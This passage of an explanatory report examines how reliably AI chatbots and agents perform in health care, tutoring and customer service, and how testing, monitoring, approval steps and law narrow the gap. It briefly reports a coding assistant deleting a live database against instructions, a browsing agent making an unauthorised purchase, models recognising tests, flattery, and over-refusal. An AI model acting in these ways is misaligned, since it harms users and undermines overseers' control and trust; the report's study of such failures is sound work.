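The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few members of the public would add. This gave the journalists a source they could check, but also gave the assistants another way to fail. Broadcasters also have a commercial and professional interest in the subject, since people who read an AI summary may not visit the original article. The answers date from spring 2025, and the BBC had already seen some improvement since a similar test a few months earlier.

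The figure was even higher in an audit of health answers, in which two experts judged 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers problematic. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, HealthDay (2026) reported.

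CIDRAP's headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, applies this result to medical questions in general. Tiller and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that attract misinformation and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards it. Someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen with food would probably get a good answer more than half the time. The audit is better evidence about the answers people get when they already hold a false belief, because their questions are likely to contain it.

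The researchers collected their answers in February 2025 and published the results in April 2026, by which time all five companies had newer models.

### Health systems and the people watching them

The best evidence of benefit in health care comes from AI Consult, a tool that clinicians, rather than patients, use at Penda Health's primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It uses an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation when it detects a possible problem. The clinician decides whether to change anything.

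Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and both had an interest in a good result. The researchers found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may be hard to detect from patients' reports.

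Making the tool available was not enough to produce the benefit. Clinicians at first left many red warnings unresolved, and Penda had to coach them and have colleagues encourage them to use the tool. The clinicians also had the training to reject a bad suggestion, so a study like this can show that the model helps a clinician but not how well it would help a parent using it alone at home.

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, talks directly to patients. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These improvements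 were larger than those in the waiting-list group.

Those percentages are changes from the start of the trial, and part of each would have happened without Therabot. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting treatment, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's replies from the effect of receiving attention and expecting to improve. A comparison with a general-purpose chatbot or a human therapist would have more practical value.

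Staff read Therabot's conversations after the messages had been sent and contacted participants when they saw a danger or an unsuitable reply. This could have limited the damage from a harmful message but would not have stopped it from arriving. Google's AMIE was supervised more closely in the Boston study, where a doctor watched every chat live. Neither trial shows how the system would perform without supervision, and a company with millions of users would need a very large staff to supervise conversations in the same way.

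### Three trials of AI tutors

Students may not learn from an AI tutor even when its explanations are correct, so researchers have to measure what students learn. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 did this and got very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* tested a tutor based on Gemini. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university.

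| Trial | Conditions of use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led sessions for eight weeks | Maths scores up by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Students could use the AI tutor but seldom did | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without AI |
| US university | Some sections of a course had access to a tutor | Final grades down by 0.37 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it, while a loss of 0.37 would leave that student ahead of only about 36%. In Sierra Leone, the gain was larger than pupils typically make in a year, though the strongest pupils benefited most.

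The Tennessee result is mainly about access. If few students open a tutor, a trial can't show much about its effect on regular users. It still shows what a school can expect if it buys the product and leaves students to find it, as many schools do with software.

The fall in grades at the university is harder to explain. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, or relied on it instead of attending office hours, but the drop in grades alone can't establish either. In Sierra Leone, a teacher could at least see whether pupils were working through a problem or copying an answer.

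The trials also differed in the age of the students, the product, the subject and what students would otherwise have been doing, so the teachers may not explain the difference in results. An extra hour of structured maths may help more in a school with few books than at an American university. Google was also testing its own product. A trial that gave the same tutor to two groups of pupils, one with a teacher leading and one without, would measure the teachers' effect much better than a comparison between countries.

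### What the better results have in common

Penda's tool did a narrow task, a trained person checked its output, and its users had learned how to work with it. Teachers were in charge of the Sierra Leone tutor. Commonwealth Bank limits what its model can do in a fraud dispute, whereas New York's chatbot gave business owners advice on any city rule, and they had to find the mistakes themselves.

This pattern fits the failures described in earlier sections, but it doesn't prove that supervision caused the good results. Penda's clinicians were present in both groups, so the study measured the effect of adding the AI but couldn't measure how much the clinicians improved on the AI alone. Companies also can't assume that human involvement always helps, since physicians using GPT-5.4 on NOHARM's written cases scored below many AI systems working alone.

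Systems built for narrow tasks have a clearer advantage, because a company can list most of the requests in advance and test them. But these systems also leave more people without help. A customer whose parcel arrived broken, for example, still needs a person to call if the chatbot handles only parcel tracking.

News coverage makes it hard to judge how typical these cases are, because reporters write about a chatbot that tells employers to take their workers' tips but not about one that gives the correct opening hours of a licensing office. If Klarna's assistant had mishandled 1% of its conversations in its first month, 23,000 customers would have had cause to complain, and the other 2.28 million conversations would have gone unreported. Companies are selective in the opposite direction, since a business with a poor resolution rate has little reason to publish it.

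Surveys can cover AI projects that neither reporters nor press offices mention. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, only one in four AI projects had delivered the return the company expected, according to Fortune. Financial return doesn't directly measure reliability, since a chatbot can cost more than it saves even if it answers nearly every customer correctly, or turn a profit despite giving bad advice because it is cheap to run.

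## Testing, monitoring and design that narrow the gap

No single test catches every failure described so far, so a careful company would run some checks before release, build others into the product, and keep testing once the public starts using it.

### Repeated runs before release

The simplest check is to run every test task several times and release the system only if pass^k reaches a set level. An airline might require a pass^8 of 90%. If every task were equally hard, its system would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts (0.987⁸ ≈ 0.90). A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts on average could reach that level only by failing the same tenth of the tasks every time, like the first airline assistant.

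Eight attempts cost eight times as much as one and can still miss a serious fault. A system that gets a request wrong one time in 20 has a 66% chance of passing all eight. If the airline simply reruns the test after a failure, the chance of passing at least one round rises to 89%. The airline therefore needs to decide beforehand what happens after a failure. It also needs more attempts at the requests where a mistake would do most harm. About 60 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-20 failure at least once.

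Repeating an identical test doesn't show whether the result depends on how the test was built. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a safety claim about a health chatbot should report how the result changes with the wording of the case, the answer format and the marking method.

### Trials with real users

When models answered the four emergency cases in free text, 60% of the replies made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Only a trial with people can show whether patients would check or report it.

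A company could randomly assign people to use either the new system or whatever they would otherwise use, then compare their decisions. It would release the system only if the people using it made decisions at least as safe as those of the other group. The Oxford trial paid its participants less than £3,000 in total. Writing realistic cases, getting doctors to agree on the answers, and waiting for the results are larger burdens.

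Such a trial can measure only fairly common errors. It needs nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 10% to 15% at the usual level of statistical significance. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 in each.

Developers can also test a system in ways that fall between a benchmark and a full trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, listed several in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, they include consultations with trained actors and "shadow deployment", in which the system processes real cases but its output isn't used in anyone's care. Shadow deployment is safe for patients but can't show how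 they would respond to the advice.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has a product can also test the new model by replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does. Williams and colleagues compared this method with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, which uses real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the usual test was close to chance at 54%.

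Replays also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled almost all traditional test items as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of replayed ones.

If the replay software had matched the real product perfectly, the worst forecasting error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Tools are especially hard to reproduce, because OpenAI can't let an unreleased model delete real files during a test. Instead, it had a second model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by its own staff. A third model tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original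 session, the code at the time and records of past tool responses.

Once a company has built the replay software, it can reuse it for every release. But each replay covers only the next reply, so the company can't see what the user would do with that reply. A new company has no past conversations of its own to replay, but it could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

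OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Anthropic has also used a resampling test to look for destructive actions by its models.

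### Fixed rules and confirmation

A company can enforce strict rules, such as refund limits, with ordinary code instead of relying on the model. When the customer returns her jacket, the model would pass the order number to a refund program. The program would look up what the buyer paid, subtract any collection fee, and cap the refund at that amount. The limit would hold regardless of how long the conversation lasted or what the customer argued.

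An instruction to the model gives no such guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant could not have done this if its access permissions had not allowed it to delete the database.

Code applies a rule to the facts it receives, and those can be wrong. If nobody asks whether the jacket was a present, the program will send the right amount to the wrong person. The model's reply could also give the amount as $80 when the program will pay only $60, which would put the shop in much the same position as Air Canada. The program should therefore also write the sentence that states the amount.

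Engineers have to turn each policy into code and update it when the policy changes. This approach suits refunds better than medicine, since nobody can write out the right reply to every question about a sick child. It can still work for a narrow medical task. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system for use under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol.

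An action can follow every rule and still not be what the customer wants, so the software can wait for the customer's approval before doing anything that can't be undone. Code should produce the approval screen too, with details such as "$60 to the card ending 4417", because a summary by the model could repeat the model's mistake. The customer with the jacket could then object that her sister had paid.

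The payment system has to reject any order the user hasn't approved. Otherwise the model can skip asking for approval, as OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator did when it made an unauthorised purchase. People who have to approve every small step soon stop reading the requests, so a company should ask only when an action matters. For other actions, it can give users an hour to cancel.

### When to hand over to a person

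A system can also pass a request to staff when its confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a company's system receives 10,000 requests and would get 1,000 of them wrong.

| System's confidence | Requests | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 6,000 | 120 |
| 80% to 95% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 50% to 80% | 1,000 | 330 |
| Under 50% | 500 | 300 |

If the system hands staff every request below 80% confidence, they receive 1,500 requests and 370 of the system's errors still get through. The next table assumes that staff get 5% of the requests they handle wrong.

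| Hand over below | Requests passed to staff | System errors that get through | Total errors, including staff's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 700 | 725 |
| 80% | 1,500 | 370 | 445 |
| 95% | 4,000 | 120 | 320 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% sends staff another 2,500 requests, most of which the system would have handled correctly, and prevents 125 errors. Staff therefore handle 20 extra requests for each error avoided. The company might not find that worthwhile for seat changes, but a health service probably would for possible emergencies.

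These numbers assume that the system's confidence is a good guide to whether it is correct. For a randomly chosen success and failure, its confidence would be higher for the success about 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, handing over 1,500 requests would still leave about 850 system errors.

Comparing two answers can help when stated confidence doesn't. The airline's second assistant, which fails at random one time in ten, could prepare each booking change twice and hand the request to staff if the results differ. If its errors are independent and it always makes the same kind of mistake, it will hand over 18% of requests and get 1% wrong. Comparing answers doesn't help with the first assistant's infant bookings, which need a fixed rule sending them to staff. Fixed rules also suit danger signs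 that a company can list in advance, such as a fever in a baby under three months.

A handover works only if someone is available. The father is asking at eleven at night, so a queue that opens at nine the next morning is no use to him. The system should instead give him the number of a nurse line or emergency service that is open.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first. If a system has ten million conversations a day and the new version handles 1% of them, or 100,000, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would do harm about ten times a day instead of 1,000. If the old version failed once in 100,000 conversations, the company would expect one failure a day in that many conversations and would quickly notice ten.

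A trial works only if the company measures the right thing for long enough. OpenAI's trial of its flattering update measured user approval, so it did not reveal the problem. A two-day trial would also fail to detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

Reviewers can look for failures that automatic counts miss, though they can't read everything. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read all 500 and find 200 bad ones, then read a random 500 of the rest and find one. That rate suggests about 199 bad conversations among the 99,500 the filter didn't flag, for an estimated total of 399, nearly twice what the filter found. An estimate based on a single case is very uncertain, but reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would have found none of the unflagged failures.

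Language models can do some of the reviewing, but they sometimes disagree with each other. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, two marking models disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten cases, and on 11 of 24 answers in a sample chosen to include hard ones. When the researchers asked a physician about the disputed answers, most of the disagreement was about what care the patient needed rather than what the reply had recommended. Reviewers therefore need a written standard as well as medical knowledge.

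Systems also need testing after launch. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. OpenAI now runs automatic monitoring whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. A smaller company that pays to use another company's model could rerun a fixed test every night, as Innolitics has suggested to the FDA, to catch changes that the supplier doesn't announce.

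Users' reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as they did with Claude's server problems. To reproduce a fault, engineers need to know which model version and instructions the user had, so the software should save these with each report. But the father may never find out that an answer was wrong, in which case he won't report it.

The company also needs to keep the previous version ready and decide in advance what failure rate would make it switch back. Switching back protects later users but doesn't help people who have already followed bad advice.

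### Why requirements rise with autonomy

Suppose an AI assistant drafts replies to customers for an airline's staff and gets 10% of them wrong. If staff catch nine out of ten mistakes, 1% of customers receive a wrong reply. A system that sends its own replies would have to be right 99% of the time to do as well. Rushed staff might catch only half the mistakes, and 5% of customers would then get a wrong reply. A company should therefore measure how many errors its staff catch before relying on them to make up for a weaker system.

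Longer tasks require each step to be even more reliable. If an agent takes ten steps without a check, and every step must be right, it needs 99% success on each one to complete 90% of its tasks.

In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests rating medical AI on how independently it acts and on how much harm a wrong output could do. A system that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would need less evidence than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice can also rank high. Innolitics reports that telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks well above suggesting a cream for poison ivy, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that systems for patients may need tighter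 controls than systems for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot errors. By that reasoning, the father's chatbot needs stronger evidence than a tool that gives a nurse the same answer.

### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. These requirements do not apply yet, and the article sets no minimum score. A stated score can be wrong, as when OpenAI had to correct its published HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the test.

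An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as education, employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports in its latest update.

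An ordinary refund chatbot falls outside these high-risk fields. But since August 2026 companies have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, and the amendment left that duty in place, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

In the United States, a health chatbot's legal position depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) explains that the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products in early 2026, and that many can now avoid review if they are sold without explicit medical claims. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that products such as ChatGPT Health already meet the legal definition of a medical device and that the FDA should treat them as such.

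The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not draft guidance and changes no policy. Public comments closed on 19 October. If the FDA adopts the paper's ideas, it will test the finished product, including its instructions and filters, rather than the model alone. This would remove one of the gaps between benchmark scores and performance in use.

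Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a person, and California requires similar reminders for users the operator knows are minors. California's law exempts chatbots used only for customer service. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate, so an operator whose procedure often fails in long conversations could still comply with much of either law.

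### Whether strict rules withhold useful help

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that treating mental health chatbots as medical devices would add paperwork and cost and put useful products out of people's reach. It says these chatbots offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises and do not treat disease. Losing access could hurt people who turn to AI because they have no regular doctor or can't get an appointment.

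Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) responds to this kind of argument with the institute's finding that people regularly use chatbots as mental health tools, whatever the makers call them. A regulator therefore can't tell from a "wellness" label how a chatbot responds when a user describes a plan for suicide.

Regulators can also treat excessive caution as a failure. In the FDA's proposal, a system would lose marks for refusing reasonable questions or for sending everyone to the emergency department. That would discourage companies from passing a safety test by making their products unhelpful.

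The FDA is considering a compromise that would require less evidence before release and more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours it, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics would benefit from a faster route to market, but its point about versions fits the evidence on silent updates. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will adopt the compromise, because it has been reluctant to accept the same trade-off for other devices, and adds that the monitoring rules may require new legal powers.

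The trade makes most sense where a company can detect and correct mistakes, as with a refund. It is much riskier for the father's question, because the first families to use the system would suffer the consequences of any fault. Monitoring might not reveal the fault, since a chat log can show what the system advised but not whether his daughter got to hospital in time.
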